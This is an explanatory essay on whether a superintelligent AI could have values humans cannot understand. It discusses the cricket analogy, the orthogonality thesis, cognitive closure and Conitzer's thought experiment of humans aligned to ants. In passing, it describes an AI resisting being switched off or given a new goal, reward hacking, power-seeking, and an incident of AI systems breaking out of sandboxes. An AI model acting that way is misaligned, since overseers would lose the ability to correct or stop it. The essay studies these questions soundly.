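# Whether a highly capable AI would hold values humans cannot understand, and the comparison with humans and crickets

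## What it would mean not to understand an AI's values

A cricket has no idea why people keep promises or prove theorems. Some argue by analogy that humans would be equally unable to understand the values of a far more capable artificial intelligence (AI). The AI would care about certain things and act on them, but people could not understand its reasons.

The comparison with crickets combines several questions: how much more intelligent the AI is than people, what it wants and whether people want it too, whether they could understand an aim they don't share if someone explained it, and whether they fail to understand the AI's aims or only its methods. For a cricket, the answers all point to the same conclusion, so these look like one question. For an AI, they might not. An AI could reason better than every living mathematician and want something simple enough for a child to write down.

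### Intelligence, goals and moral truth

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the idea, describes a superintelligence as an AI that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, 2022). His earlier paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. That definition leaves out wisdom, taste and any sense of what is worth doing, so calling a system superintelligent doesn't tell us what its goals would be.

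A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach another goal. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, illustrates the difference with the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine that Bostrom introduced in 2003. The machine mines ore to get raw material and wants raw material to make paperclips, but it wants paperclips for their own sake. Petersen points out that an instrumental goal can be tested by whether it helps, so if mining stops helping, the machine can drop it and try something else. There is no such test for a final goal, because it is the standard by which the agent judges everything else. Questions about an AI's values are mostly about its final goals.

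The line between final and instrumental goals is less firm than the paperclip example suggests. When Scrooge comes to prefer cheer to money, we could say that he gained a new final goal, or that he always wanted happiness and found a better way to get it. Petersen doubts that there is a definite fact about which description is correct. If he is right, working out what an agent ultimately values takes some interpretation, even for a human we know well.

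Moral realism is the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks or wants. If it is true, a very intelligent system might discover moral facts that people have missed, and its values might then look strange for the same reason advanced physics does.

### Four senses of understanding a value

A person who says she understands someone's values may mean that she can state them, that she can predict conduct from them, that she can see why anyone would care about them, or that she has the concepts needed to express them. Bostrom's example of an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, helps distinguish these meanings.

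One short sentence is enough to state this goal, but it leaves some details undefined. Petersen asks of the paperclip maximizer whether staples count, whether a clip 20 nanometres long counts, and whether a thing is still a paperclip when no paper remains for it to hold. One could also ask whether a chip of shell is a grain of sand, or where the island ends at low tide. Such details could matter a good deal with a powerful machine. But a person can raise these questions and follow the possible answers, which a cricket cannot do with a theorem.

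The machine's behaviour is also fairly easy to predict, at least in outline. It will go to the beach or send equipment there, keep a tally and guard the tally against error. It will probably also try to prevent anyone from switching it off halfway or giving it a different goal, since either would stop it from finishing the count. Bostrom argues that this last prediction holds for a wide range of final goals, so someone who knows almost nothing about a machine's goal, and could not state it, can still make the prediction. Conversely, an observer may know exactly what the machine is for and still have no idea which counting method it will invent. Some writers use the word "values" in such a thin sense that understanding an AI's values only means being able to predict what it does. In *Why will we be extra wrong about AI values*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an AI's values are just what the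 AI does, in the sense in which a refrigerator values keeping its contents cold.

It is hard to see the point of what the sand-counter does. People might count sand to win a bet or finish a geological survey, but the machine has no further purpose like these. *Human Values Are Contingent*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, offers a guess about why its goal is so hard to imagine. Early humans needed to predict one another's behavior, and because their brains were much alike, each could use their own as a template for guessing at the others. A person trying to imagine wanting to know the number of grains on Boracay for its own sake has no such template.

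Philosophers have also imagined humans whose values are hard to understand. Bostrom borrows an example from Derek Parfit, who described a man with "Future-Tuesday-Indifference". The man cares about his pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about those that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would rather have a very painful operation next Tuesday than a much milder one next Wednesday. Parfit stipulates that the man has no false belief and no hidden reason. Anyone could state this preference and use it to book the man's appointments, but it is less clear that anyone could see the point of it.

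Having the concepts is a more basic requirement. People have the concepts needed to understand the sand-counter, since they know what a grain, a number and an island are. The cricket can't want a proof of the theorem, because that requires some idea of proof, and a cricket has none that even a patient teacher could build on. Lacking a concept differs from lacking a word. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Russian, which requires speakers to distinguish a lighter from a darker blue where English has one general term. An English speaker can still see both shades and quickly learn the two words.

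A cricket that falls silent at a footstep has predicted a little about people, but it fails to understand them in every other sense. A human facing the sand-counter fails only to see the point of counting sand. Anyone who says that people "could not understand" a superintelligence needs to say which of these failures they mean, because the failures differ greatly in how bad they would be and in what anyone could do about them.

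### Different, alien and incomprehensible values

Two people have different values, in the everyday sense, when they rank familiar goods differently. Scrooge before his conversion and the neighbours he disappoints all know what money and company are, and have presumably wanted both. Bostrom thinks such differences look larger to us than they are. He writes that Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, and Benny Hill, the television comedian, seem very different because we have only human minds to compare them with. In the space of all possible minds, they are close together.

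An alien value is one that humans do not share, whether or not they can understand it. Bostrom holds that an artificial mind could be more alien than a creature from another planet. The creature would have evolved, so it would not be surprising if it cared about food, injury or its offspring, whereas an artificial mind need not care about any of these at all. The sand-counter's goal is alien in this sense, though it is comprehensible in most senses. Joe Carlsmith, in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, also uses "alien motivations" to mean strange ones. He considers it extremely dangerous to depend on smarter-than-human AIs with such motivations to turn down chances to gain power over people. That danger does not depend on the motivations being unintelligible.

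An incomprehensible value is one that humans lack the concepts to grasp, even with explanation and time. The last condition excludes values that are merely new or difficult. It also creates a problem of evidence, because any value a writer can describe is one that humans can comprehend. Conitzer faces the same problem in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* when he discusses what a superintelligence might be able to do, because a human author cannot give examples of options that no human could have thought of. He uses an analogy with animals instead. This is probably the main reason the argument relies so heavily on such analogies, and why it matters so much whether they are good.

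It also matters whether humans would be unable to understand some of an AI's values or all of them. An AI might care about honesty, short proofs and something humans have no concept of, which would be enough to make the weaker claim true. The stronger claim rules out any overlap, and it is hard to see how it could cover instrumental goals. If Bostrom is right, an AI with final goals we cannot understand would usually still have reason to keep itself running, and people understand that reason very well. The stronger claim can therefore apply at most to final goals. The distinction also matters in practice, because people who understand part of what an AI wants have something to check its behaviour against, and possibly something to bargain with.

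### Four ways for an AI to be alien

Pierucci and colleagues classify the senses in which writers call AI alien, and they separate most of the ideas that the cricket comparison combines. One sense concerns capability. For this they cite Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who describes advanced AI as an "alien mind" because an unfamiliar process produced it and because it surpasses people in some respects and is merely different in others. An AI could be alien in this sense and have entirely ordinary aims.

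An AI could also have alien goals, which differ from what people intend but which people can still describe. In the Persona Selection Model of Marks, Lindsey and Olah, a language model first learns to imitate many personas, or characters with recognisable traits and aims. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose goals ordinary psychological vocabulary describes fairly well. Marks and his co-authors contrast this with the Shoggoth view, on which the underlying model is itself an agent and only playacts the Assistant. They suggest that such an agent's goals could be "alien or inscrutable". An inscrutable goal differs from an alien one in that people might be unable to describe it even if they found it.

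Alien ideas are ones that humans were unlikely to think of. Pierucci and colleagues take this case from Artiles and co-authors, who define an "alien space of science" as the coherent lines of research that existing scientific communities would probably never propose. Once someone proposes one, scientists can assess it like any other hypothesis. An alien value would be one that had not occurred to anyone but that people could come to understand, and perhaps even adopt.

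Only alien concepts go further. The paper's central claim is that a language model may represent and use distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept, though it leaves to experiment whether any actual model does so. The paper separates locating such a representation (a pattern of activity inside the model that stands for some feature of its input or task) from interpreting it. Researchers might find where the pattern occurs, measure when it is active and change the model's behaviour by altering it, without being able to say what it is about. In terms of the four senses of understanding, they would have some prediction, but only a label in place of a statement.

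The possibility that an AI has concepts humans cannot grasp comes closest to what the cricket comparison needs. But such an AI could still use those concepts to pursue a goal humans understand, such as counting grains of sand. For its values to be incomprehensible too, its final goal would have to depend on those concepts, and having them doesn't guarantee that.

### Beetles, ants, mice and a goldfish

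Writers on AI have compared people with lesser animals for decades, though mostly to make points about power or the size of a gap. In his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*, the science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of "rabbits, robins, or chimpanzees". The publisher's description of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* makes a similar point about control with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves.

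Bostrom uses insects to show how large the gap in intelligence could be. He writes in his 2014 book that it might be misleading to picture a superintelligence as smart in the way a scientific genius is smart compared with an average person, and that it would be better to picture it as smart in the way an average person is "smart compared with a beetle or a worm". *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, a review of the book in Reason, quotes the line about the beetle, and Grossi gives the whole sentence in his notes. Petersen summarises the book as saying that a superintelligence would dwarf human abilities as ours dwarf those of a mouse, and credits the mouse to a 2010 paper by David Chalmers. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a passage included in the reading guide *Superintelligence 8*, also describes Bostrom's comparison as one between a man and a mouse, then asks what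 follows if an elephant and a mouse are the better comparison. He objects that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a matching gain in power. A similar doubt applies to understanding, since an AI could be far more capable than humans without having concepts they lack.

The author and neuroscientist Sam Harris uses ants to illustrate indifference. In his 2016 TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, he observes that people do not hate ants and sometimes take care to step over them, yet kill them "without a qualm" when a building has to go up (transcript on Amara). Understanding architecture would not make the ants safer. Harris worries that machines could treat people with similar disregard.

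Conitzer's ants are closer to the cricket, because they do fail to understand. He imagines memoirs written by humans whom ants have somehow aligned with the ants' interests. In one memoir, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters in defence of a colony, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the nests to spear them. The ants have no way of understanding what an anteater farm is, but this is a failure to understand the humans' plan rather than the wish behind it, to kill anteaters, which is very simple.

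The closest documented relative of the cricket comparison involves a goldfish. In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, More recalls an interview in which Vinge proposed bringing Mark Twain forward to 1997 by time machine. Vinge thought one could explain the modern world to Twain in a day or two, and that he would love it. A goldfish given the same tour would remain "permanently clueless". Twain would need only information, which the goldfish would be unable to use. An unfamiliar value differs from an incomprehensible one in the same way. But Vinge was talking about the world after a technological transformation, and the values of machines would be only part of that world. The version with a cricket, promises and theorems has no documented originator.

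### Five views

The view closest to the cricket comparison is that a superintelligence would have at least some important values that no explanation could make clear to a human. An opposing view is that an AI's goals might be bizarre yet easy to state, as the sand-counter's is. A 2015 post on Oxford University Press's blog calls the underlying idea, that superintelligent agents can have any desires, "Humeanism about superintelligence", after David Hume. Others hold that sufficient intelligence leads to moral truth, so a superintelligence would end up with better values than ours, which we could perhaps learn to recognise as better. A more radical reply is that incomprehensible values are impossible, because we can credit a being with values only to the extent that we can make sense of what it does. The remaining view is that people and AI need common norms of conduct or justification, whatever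 the AI turns out to value.

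## The case that AI values would be beyond human understanding

Written out in full, the cricket comparison is an argument with three premises and a conclusion.

1. A cricket lacks the concepts, such as promise and proof, on which many human values depend.
2. A mind that lacks a concept and cannot acquire it cannot understand a value that depends on that concept.
3. A capable enough AI would stand to humans as humans stand to crickets.
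4. So some of the AI's values would be beyond human understanding.

The conclusion covers only some of the AI's values because the argument starts from many human values, not all of them. People also want to eat and to avoid injury, and those wants require no concept of proof. An AI as far beyond us as we are beyond crickets could likewise have some values that we lacked the concepts to understand and others that we recognised at once. Concluding that we could understand none of its values would require showing that it wanted nothing familiar, and the comparison with crickets gives no reason to think that. The values we could not understand might be minor tastes, or they might include one for which the AI would sacrifice everything else.

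The third premise requires the AI to have concepts that humans cannot acquire, and final goals that depend on those concepts. A wide gap in intelligence is not enough. The best-known arguments about the limits of human thought support the claim about concepts, but they don't settle what an AI would want.

### Cognitive closure

The argument depends on there being concepts that some minds cannot acquire, even with enough time and teaching. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn argues that we have no right to expect human minds to be able to acquire every concept. He calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property. A monkey may grasp things that are closed to a rat, and humans may grasp things that are closed to a monkey, such as what an electron is. Closure is a fact about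 the mind and has no bearing on whether the property exists, just as electrons were real before there were physicists.

His own example is consciousness. He is sure that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces experience, but he thinks humans can never form a concept of that property. Introspection acquaints us with our experiences but does not show how they depend on the brain. Perception presents the brain as an object in space, and no spatial property seems to be the right kind to explain an experience. Inference does not help either, because explaining physical observations only ever requires more physical concepts. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), a reply to him in the journal *dialectica*, rejects the step from how human minds work to what they can never know.

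The cricket argument can survive if McGinn is wrong about consciousness, since it needs only some limit on the concepts humans can form. He makes a more relevant point in passing, that a mind able to reason cannot necessarily grasp every concept. A man born blind cannot grasp what it is like to see red, and no human can conceive of what a bat experiences when it finds its way by echoes. People lack these concepts because they lack the experiences, even though the experiences are not especially complicated.

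An AI might hold a value humans cannot understand if it had a kind of experience with no human counterpart and wanted more of it for its own sake. People could describe this value in general terms and predict that the AI would seek out whatever produced the experience. They might even understand its appeal by analogy with a love of music. But they would have no concept of the experience itself. Even in this case, which assumes that the AI has experiences at all, people would still understand much about the value.

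McGinn also holds that greater general intelligence would not remove closure. Our descendants could have much larger frontal lobes and still be unable to solve the mind–body problem if they kept forming their concepts from perception and introspection. This helps the cricket argument by explaining why a brilliant person could not come to understand an AI's values simply by studying harder. But it also means that a vastly more intelligent AI could have the same gaps in its concepts as we do if it formed them the same way, so the argument works only if the AI forms concepts differently.

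A mind that cannot understand something may still notice that it is missing something. McGinn imagines a "Humean mind", whose ideas are all copies of sense impressions. It could never think about atoms, so it could never explain why heating a gas raises its pressure, but it could see that something needed explaining. He expects such a mind, if it were curious, to be permanently puzzled and to mistake its own limits for something eerie in the world. People might be in this position with an AI. Its conduct could look arbitrary to us but be orderly in terms of concepts we lacked. But people could say the same of an AI whose conduct really was arbitrary, and it is hard to see how they would tell the two apart.

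### The rat in the maze

The linguist Noam Chomsky thinks biology should lead us to expect limits of this kind. Rats can learn very complicated mazes, but Chomsky (2014) writes in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* that they cannot learn to run a prime-number maze however much training they get, because they lack the concept of a prime. *Cognitive Capacity*, a blog post about an interview with him, describes a maze in which the rat has to turn the same way at every prime-numbered branch (the second, third, fifth and so on), perhaps as far as the ninety-seventh, to reach its reward.

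Chomsky cites no experiment to show that human understanding has limits, but he supports the claim with an analogy to the body as well as the example of rats. The genes that enable people to grow arms and legs also prevent them from growing wings. He sees no reason why the mind should be different, so he concludes that whatever equips us to form some concepts also keeps us from forming others. What counts as a mystery therefore depends on the species. An intelligence with a different structure might find our deepest problems simple and wonder why we can't solve them, much as we watch the rat take wrong turns.

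The physicist David Deutsch holds that people who have learned to look for ever better explanations can make progress without bound. Chomsky answers that something infinite can still have limits. English has infinitely many sentences but no Greek ones, and the infinite set of integers leaves out most of the real numbers. So people could go on discovering things forever and still never reach some particular concept, though this doesn't show that there are concepts we will never reach.

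The maze is a better model for an AI with ordinary aims and baffling methods than for one with values humans cannot understand. The rat can't work out the route, but it wants the reward, and a human who ran the maze for a reward would want something the rat understands very well. A closer parallel for values would be a mathematician who cares about prime numbers for their own sake, since the rat has no concept of prime numbers.

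Unlike rats, people can sometimes work around an ability they lack. Chomsky mentions that humans cannot navigate as ants and bees do but can sometimes match them with instruments. He also recalls that Isaac Newton considered it absurd for one body to attract another without touching it, but later physicists grew used to the idea because the theory worked. According to Chomsky, science gave up trying to make the world itself intelligible and settled for intelligible theories about it. People might likewise find a theory that accurately predicted what an AI would pursue, which would put them in a much better position than the cricket, even if they still had no idea why anyone would want those things.

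In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms that neural networks learn when they generalise to new cases. They call this the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism". A network that generalises has picked up regularities in the world, and regularities allow a shorter description, but a short description need not be intelligible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a zip file does not obviously give more understanding than the original. They argue that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain neural networks by the mechanisms inside them, cannot succeed unless the conjecture is true. That gives researchers a reason to hope the conjecture is true, but it is not evidence that it is.

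### Explanations nobody could follow

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, gives two reasons why an AI might not be able to explain itself to people. The first, "unexplainability", is a limit on what the AI can offer, since for some of its decisions no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. The second, "incomprehensibility", is a limit on what people can take in, since for some decisions no human could completely understand any completely accurate explanation.

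Yampolskiy illustrates unexplainability with a neural network that decides on mortgage applications by weighing a hundred facts about each applicant. Listing all hundred facts with their weights would be accurate but of little use to anyone. The applicant would understand an explanation that named only the two facts that counted most, but it would be inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and the decision might have been different without them. Yampolskiy generalises from this using a result about data compression. There are 2^N strings of N binary digits but only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. He infers that some decisions have no accurate explanation shorter than a full copy of whatever produced them.

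Incomprehensibility is the problem that people may be unable to understand an AI's explanation even when it is complete. A chess program can justify giving up its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in twelve moves. But such a justification is a proof, and proofs can be too long or complex for anyone to check. Similarly, a programmer could rewrite a whole neural network as a tree of "if" statements that people could read but not understand. Yampolskiy also thinks that some concepts demand more intelligence than any human has. When a small child asks where babies come from, adults may simplify by describing a seed and an egg, or make up a story about a stork. He expects a superintelligence to be at least as far above us as adults are above small children, so it would also have to either oversimplify or make something up.

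Complete accuracy is a very high standard, though. People don't meet it when they explain themselves, and Yampolskiy points out that most of us cannot say how we recognise a face. Values can also be clear without a completely accurate explanation. The mortgage applicant cannot follow a hundred weights but knows that the lender wants its money back. Yampolskiy's argument would apply to an AI's values only if the final goal itself were too complicated to summarise, for example because it was spread over billions of weights. Compression theory shows that some strings have no shorter form, but not that any AI's goal is like that.

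A goal that nobody could summarise would still differ from one to which we were cognitively closed. McGinn says his own problem is hard for us because of its type, not its size. With a very large goal, we might understand each piece but be unable to hold the whole in mind. Such a goal would not be strictly incomprehensible, because a person with unlimited time could work through it, but for anyone with an ordinary lifespan the practical result would be the same.

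The same worry appears in discussions of how companies decide whether an advanced AI system is safe. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) suggests that knowing we cannot understand a system might be useful. The paper takes seriously an argument from the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that human concepts and imagination might be inadequate for understanding a superintelligence. But it treats a recent incident related to AI systems breaking out of sandboxes (isolated test environments) as mostly a matter of security engineering. That distinction seems sensible, because a system can escape for reasons its handlers fully understand.

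### Seven ways to serve an ant

Conitzer imagines humans aligned to ants to ask what successful alignment would look like across a conceptual gap. The humans are supposed to do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts, rather than what a well-informed human thinks is good for ants. Seven short memoirs, each by a human living under a different arrangement, describe the results. Conitzer assumes that each arrangement is technically possible and that nobody enhances the ants' brains.

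In the first memoir, the humans do the jobs that ants understand. They build bridges for the colony and run to spear any anteater, with little regard for their own safety, but they develop no science. When ants begin dying in large numbers for no obvious reason, the humans don't know whether this calls for a response. They keep working, not especially troubled, while the colonies collapse.

In the second memoir, the one with the anteater farms, humans have more freedom and use it to get as much satisfaction as they can from killing anteaters. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants before they spear it, which saddens them, but on average the system gives them more satisfaction than sadness. If the ants understood this, they would prefer to have no humans.

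Conitzer compares this with reward hacking, in which an AI finds a way to score well that its designers never intended. But in the usual stories, such as the paperclip maximizer, people could have foreseen the disaster and afterwards regret that they didn't. The ants could not have foreseen the farms, and no one can explain the farms to them even when they are surrounded by them. He thinks the ants' situation may be the more realistic picture of what a superintelligence would do to us, and that we might never be able to know what had happened.

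In each of the next three memoirs, the humans are under limits and a fungus is killing the ants. Under one set of limits, the humans may study whatever they like in their spare time, but their work for the ants stays much as before. They identify the fungus but don't use the knowledge. Conitzer suggests this could result from training the humans on demonstrations, or forbidding them to act on theories the ants can't understand.

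Under another arrangement, the humans are only allowed to give information, like an AI that only answers questions. They can tell the ants where food and predators are, though an ant that knows where a predator is cannot always escape it. They cannot explain infectious disease. Under the final arrangement, the humans are allowed to act on their own theories, but only through actions that ants can recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony, but they are not allowed to develop an antifungal because ants could not understand one, and many colonies die. Even this rule might not stop the humans from leading ants towards an anteater in order to enjoy rescuing them at the last minute.

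In the sixth memoir, the ants hold the Ant Hill sacred, so nobody may alter it or move ants into space, but they leave everything else to the humans. Within that rule, the humans do whatever they can to keep the ants safe. They fill Mars with laboratories, spread through the galaxy, work on controlling volcanoes and meteorites, and plan to steer the Earth out of danger as the sun changes. The ants are finally safe from the fungus and don't know that other planets exist.

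Conitzer acknowledges that some readers might settle for this rule. But the ants might have liked to live on other planets if it had meant only a slightly different hill, and the rule permanently excludes that. It protects the hill as ants conceive of it now, including whatever they would have changed if they had known more. Conitzer also doubts that anyone could cleanly separate what is sacred from what is not. An ant's concept may not even refer to something real. Similarly, some people care what happens to ghosts, and an AI that knew there were none would not know how to respect that concern.

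The last memoir replaces the fixed rule with judgement. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they could comprehend what humans comprehend. The narrator, a lowly engineer, builds spaceships that carry ants at close to the speed of light. Time passes more slowly on board, so the travellers can watch other colonies develop at high speed. The Council has decided, with some controversy, that ants would probably like this. It gave up asking them long ago and now interprets their behaviour. Conitzer likens this to approaches in which an AI is uncertain what people want and learns it from how they act.

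There may be no answer for the Council to find about what the ants on the ship would want if they understood relativity. An ant that understood it would be a very different creature, and it isn't clear that its wishes would be theirs. The Council might give up and maximise ant pleasure minus ant pain instead. Conitzer objects that this would reflect the Council's own view of what is good for ants much more than anything the ants think or want, so the humans would be benevolent rulers of the ants rather than aligned with them.

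If the ants restrict the humans to actions and ideas that ants understand, the ants die of a disease that the humans might have stopped. If they instead let the humans use everything humans know, the ants have little say in what happens.

### From strange options to strange values

The ants could face all these problems even if they could understand every value the humans held. Conitzer expects a superintelligence to have options that no human could have dreamed of, and he argues that we could not instruct it sensibly about them. In most of the memoirs, the humans want what the ants made them want, such as dead anteaters and safe colonies. An AI with entirely human values could bewilder us in the same way.

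An argument that moves from options to values has to explain how a final goal could come to depend on a concept that humans lack. The Council suggests one way this could happen. Humans start with an aim that ants might recognise, giving ants what they want, and have to apply it to near-light-speed travel, where the ants' own wishes give no answer. The humans must decide which journeys would be good for ants, and the distinctions they draw become part of their goal, even though ants cannot understand them. An AI that set out to promote human flourishing might likewise have to decide what flourishing means in situations humans cannot conceive of. The goal would still be called human flourishing, but more and more of its content would lie outside human concepts.

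Alternatively, an AI's goals might involve unfamiliar concepts from the start. If a system forms its own concepts and acquires its goals in the same training process, there is no obvious reason its goals would be limited to concepts it shares with humans. It could therefore have values humans cannot understand, though this is not necessarily likely.

### Ways out

If the memoirs show that so many approaches to alignment would fail, it is puzzling that able researchers keep working on them. Conitzer suspects that many of these researchers have in mind something more modest than an AI that is to us as we are to ants. He considers several possibilities, most of which would also be grounds for rejecting the third premise of the cricket argument.

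A superintelligence might be better than us at everything, but not by much. A talented person who studied one topic for a lifetime, perhaps with help from an AI, might just reach its level on that topic. People could then still take a useful part in decisions. Conitzer can think of two reasons to believe this. The first is that human intelligence may already be close to a local maximum, but he finds that implausible given how recently humans appeared. The second is that language, culture and AI tools may let human understanding keep growing. He takes this more seriously, but it holds only if nothing important is permanently beyond us, and he does not see how anyone could be confident of that.

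He offers quantum physics as evidence against it, because people still lack a good intuitive feel for the theory after a century. This is weaker evidence than it looks. Physicists lack the intuition, but they understand the concepts well enough to state the theory precisely, teach it to undergraduates and build devices with it. If an AI's values were no harder to understand than quantum mechanics, we would find them strange but could still discuss them.

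Another possibility is that an AI far surpasses us in only a few respects. It might release an organism that kills everyone, yet be unable to develop a truly new scientific theory or keep itself running for more than a year. Conitzer finds this more realistic than the idea that intelligence can't go far beyond the human level, and thinks it could happen before anyone can build a true superintelligence. Or an AI might imitate people so well that its scale and speed make it dangerous, although its understanding is shallow and it makes odd mistakes. He regards both possibilities as good reasons for today's alignment research, but offers no assurance in either case about a true superintelligence. An AI that could build a more powerful one might understand its successor no better than we do.

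Conitzer also imagines an AI that surpasses us intellectually in every way but has no access to what it is like to be human. He compares it to a colour scientist who knows everything about the physics of light but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, so she does not know what it is like to see red. Aligning the AI would then mean giving it the one thing it lacked. He admits that this strains his analogy of humans serving ants, since those humans do have experiences of their own. The case also reverses the cricket argument, because the AI is the one that fails to understand. Both failures could occur together, with each side missing concepts that the other has.

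Conitzer concludes that aligning a superintelligence may be a "philosophy-complete" problem. In computer science, a problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and solving it would yield solutions to all the others. By analogy, Conitzer suggests that aligning a superintelligence really well would require resolving every sensible problem in philosophy. His main examples are whether moral realism is true, which affects how far we could trust such a system to work out for itself what is right, and whether anyone can know another being's experience from the outside. But proving completeness in computer science requires showing how each of the other problems reduces to the one in question. Conitzer gives examples and says that others would not be hard to find, so his claim is a suggestive comparison. It is not obvious, for instance, that anyone must settle whether numbers exist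 before an AI can treat people well.

If McGinn is right that humans will never solve the mind–body problem, the comparison implies that aligning a superintelligence really well would also be beyond us, however long we reflected. Conitzer does not think we should give up. When computer scientists find that a problem is NP-complete, they usually stop looking for an algorithm that solves every case in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size) and look for methods that work reasonably well in practice. He hopes that long reflection, or help from AI that is advanced but not yet superhuman, might produce such methods for alignment.

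## The case that AI goals could be strange but easy to state

An AI could surpass people in every kind of reasoning and still have a final goal that can be stated in one short sentence. Besides the sand-counter, Bostrom describes an AI that calculates decimal places of pi forever and the paperclip maximizer.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom generalises from these cases to what he calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". Under this thesis, a paperclip maximizer can become more intelligent and keep the same final goal.

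The words "more or less" allow exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal. A mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, his 2013 defence of the thesis, Armstrong concedes that it is false if "taken literally". For example, an agent might want to prove the Gödel statement (roughly, a true statement that a given reasoning system cannot prove) of the more intelligent being it could become, but that statement would change with each gain in intelligence. Armstrong also sets aside goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down. He defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal of manageable complexity that does not refer to the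 agent's own intelligence.

A machine can handle a goal that is far too large for a person to summarise, so Armstrong's narrower claim allows goals that are hard to state as well as simple ones like making paperclips.

### Three arguments for the thesis

Hume thought that a belief cannot move anyone to act without a desire. A walker who learns that it will rain takes an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry. In the same way, a very intelligent machine that counts sand could be certain that its count was useless to everyone and go on counting, because it has no desire to be useful. Hume's theory is therefore a reply to people who doubt the thesis, who may reason that the machine would stop once it came to believe that counting sand is pointless. Greater intelligence would give the machine more accurate beliefs, and so better ways to count, but no new final goal.

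Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if Hume is wrong and some beliefs motivate by themselves. An agent might have a desire strong enough to override those beliefs, or it might become extremely intelligent without forming them. It might also be so unlike a human that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire, even though it is very good at bringing about some result.

Another argument relies on Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence as skill at finding means. An agent can use that skill for any end. Parfit's man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays could plan his operations flawlessly. If someone objects that no fully rational person would have his preferences, Bostrom can agree, because he makes no claim about rationality in that richer sense. This makes the thesis true partly by definition, but it still matters because skill at finding means would make a machine powerful,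 whether or not it is rational in the richer sense.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a more constructive argument in *Orthogonality*, which accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a person who has to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family. This person works out which actions will produce the most cubes and takes them, however boring the cubes are. Another mind with no family to feed could do the same planning, with its calculations connected directly to its actions.

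Decision theory offers a simple way to write this down. An agent chooses the action a with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability that action a leads to outcome o, U(o) is the value the agent assigns to that outcome, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. Learning more about the world improves P. A programmer would turn a maker of medicines into a maker of cubes by replacing U and leaving P unchanged. Armstrong says the thesis is trivially true of any AI built with a separate utility function like this. But he points out that humans and neural networks are not built this way, so he tries to avoid the assumption in most of his paper.

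### Armstrong's defence

Armstrong begins with agents that could exist in theory. One is AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises its reward signal but that no computer could run. Armstrong imagines giving a similar super-agent some goal G and asking it to design an AI that could run in the real world and pursue G. If the super-agent could succeed, such an AI is possible, even though the super-agent is not. Anyone who denies the thesis has to say that for some G the super-agent would fail. They also have to say that a human society desperate to build the AI would fail, even with a million years and enormous resources. Finally, they have to say that a society trying to achieve G itself would fail, and Armstrong thinks this contradicts everything we know about human nature.

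Armstrong then asks which goals people could give to an AI of roughly human ability. They could start with any goal that some human has had, including those of saints, serial killers and conceptual artists. People also work hard at things they don't want for their own sake. Someone with a gun to his head will fill in forms or put sharks into tanks, and the threat doesn't make him less intelligent. Armstrong suggests building the gunman and the victim into a single AI. The gunman part can be quite simple, since it only has to measure progress towards a goal G and punish or erase the rest of the system if there is none. The whole system then pursues G with all the ability of the threatened part.

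Armstrong thinks people could almost certainly use methods like this to build a human-level AI with "any human-comprehensible goal". The goal has to be comprehensible because the gunman needs a measure of progress, and people cannot write one for a value they lack the concepts to describe. If designers choose an AI's goals and succeed in installing them, those goals will be comprehensible, but goals that training produces without anyone choosing them might not be.

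Superhuman AI is the hardest case, because the process that creates it might push its goals in some direction. Armstrong considers the claim that every superintelligence built by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals. Designers who wanted a goal G outside that set would try to stop their AI from drifting away from it, so the claim implies that nearly all of them would fail, even if they knew about the danger in advance. He also imagines an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that only answers questions, and does so accurately. A human-level AI with goal G could ask the Oracle what each possible action would lead to, then choose the one that served G best. Together they would act as a superintelligence with goal G, provided the human-level AI could ask about G. Armstrong admits that these arguments do not prove the thesis for AIs that people could actually build. They are strong arguments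 against the idea that all goals converge, but weaker ones against the idea that a few types of goal are out of reach.

### What the thesis leaves open

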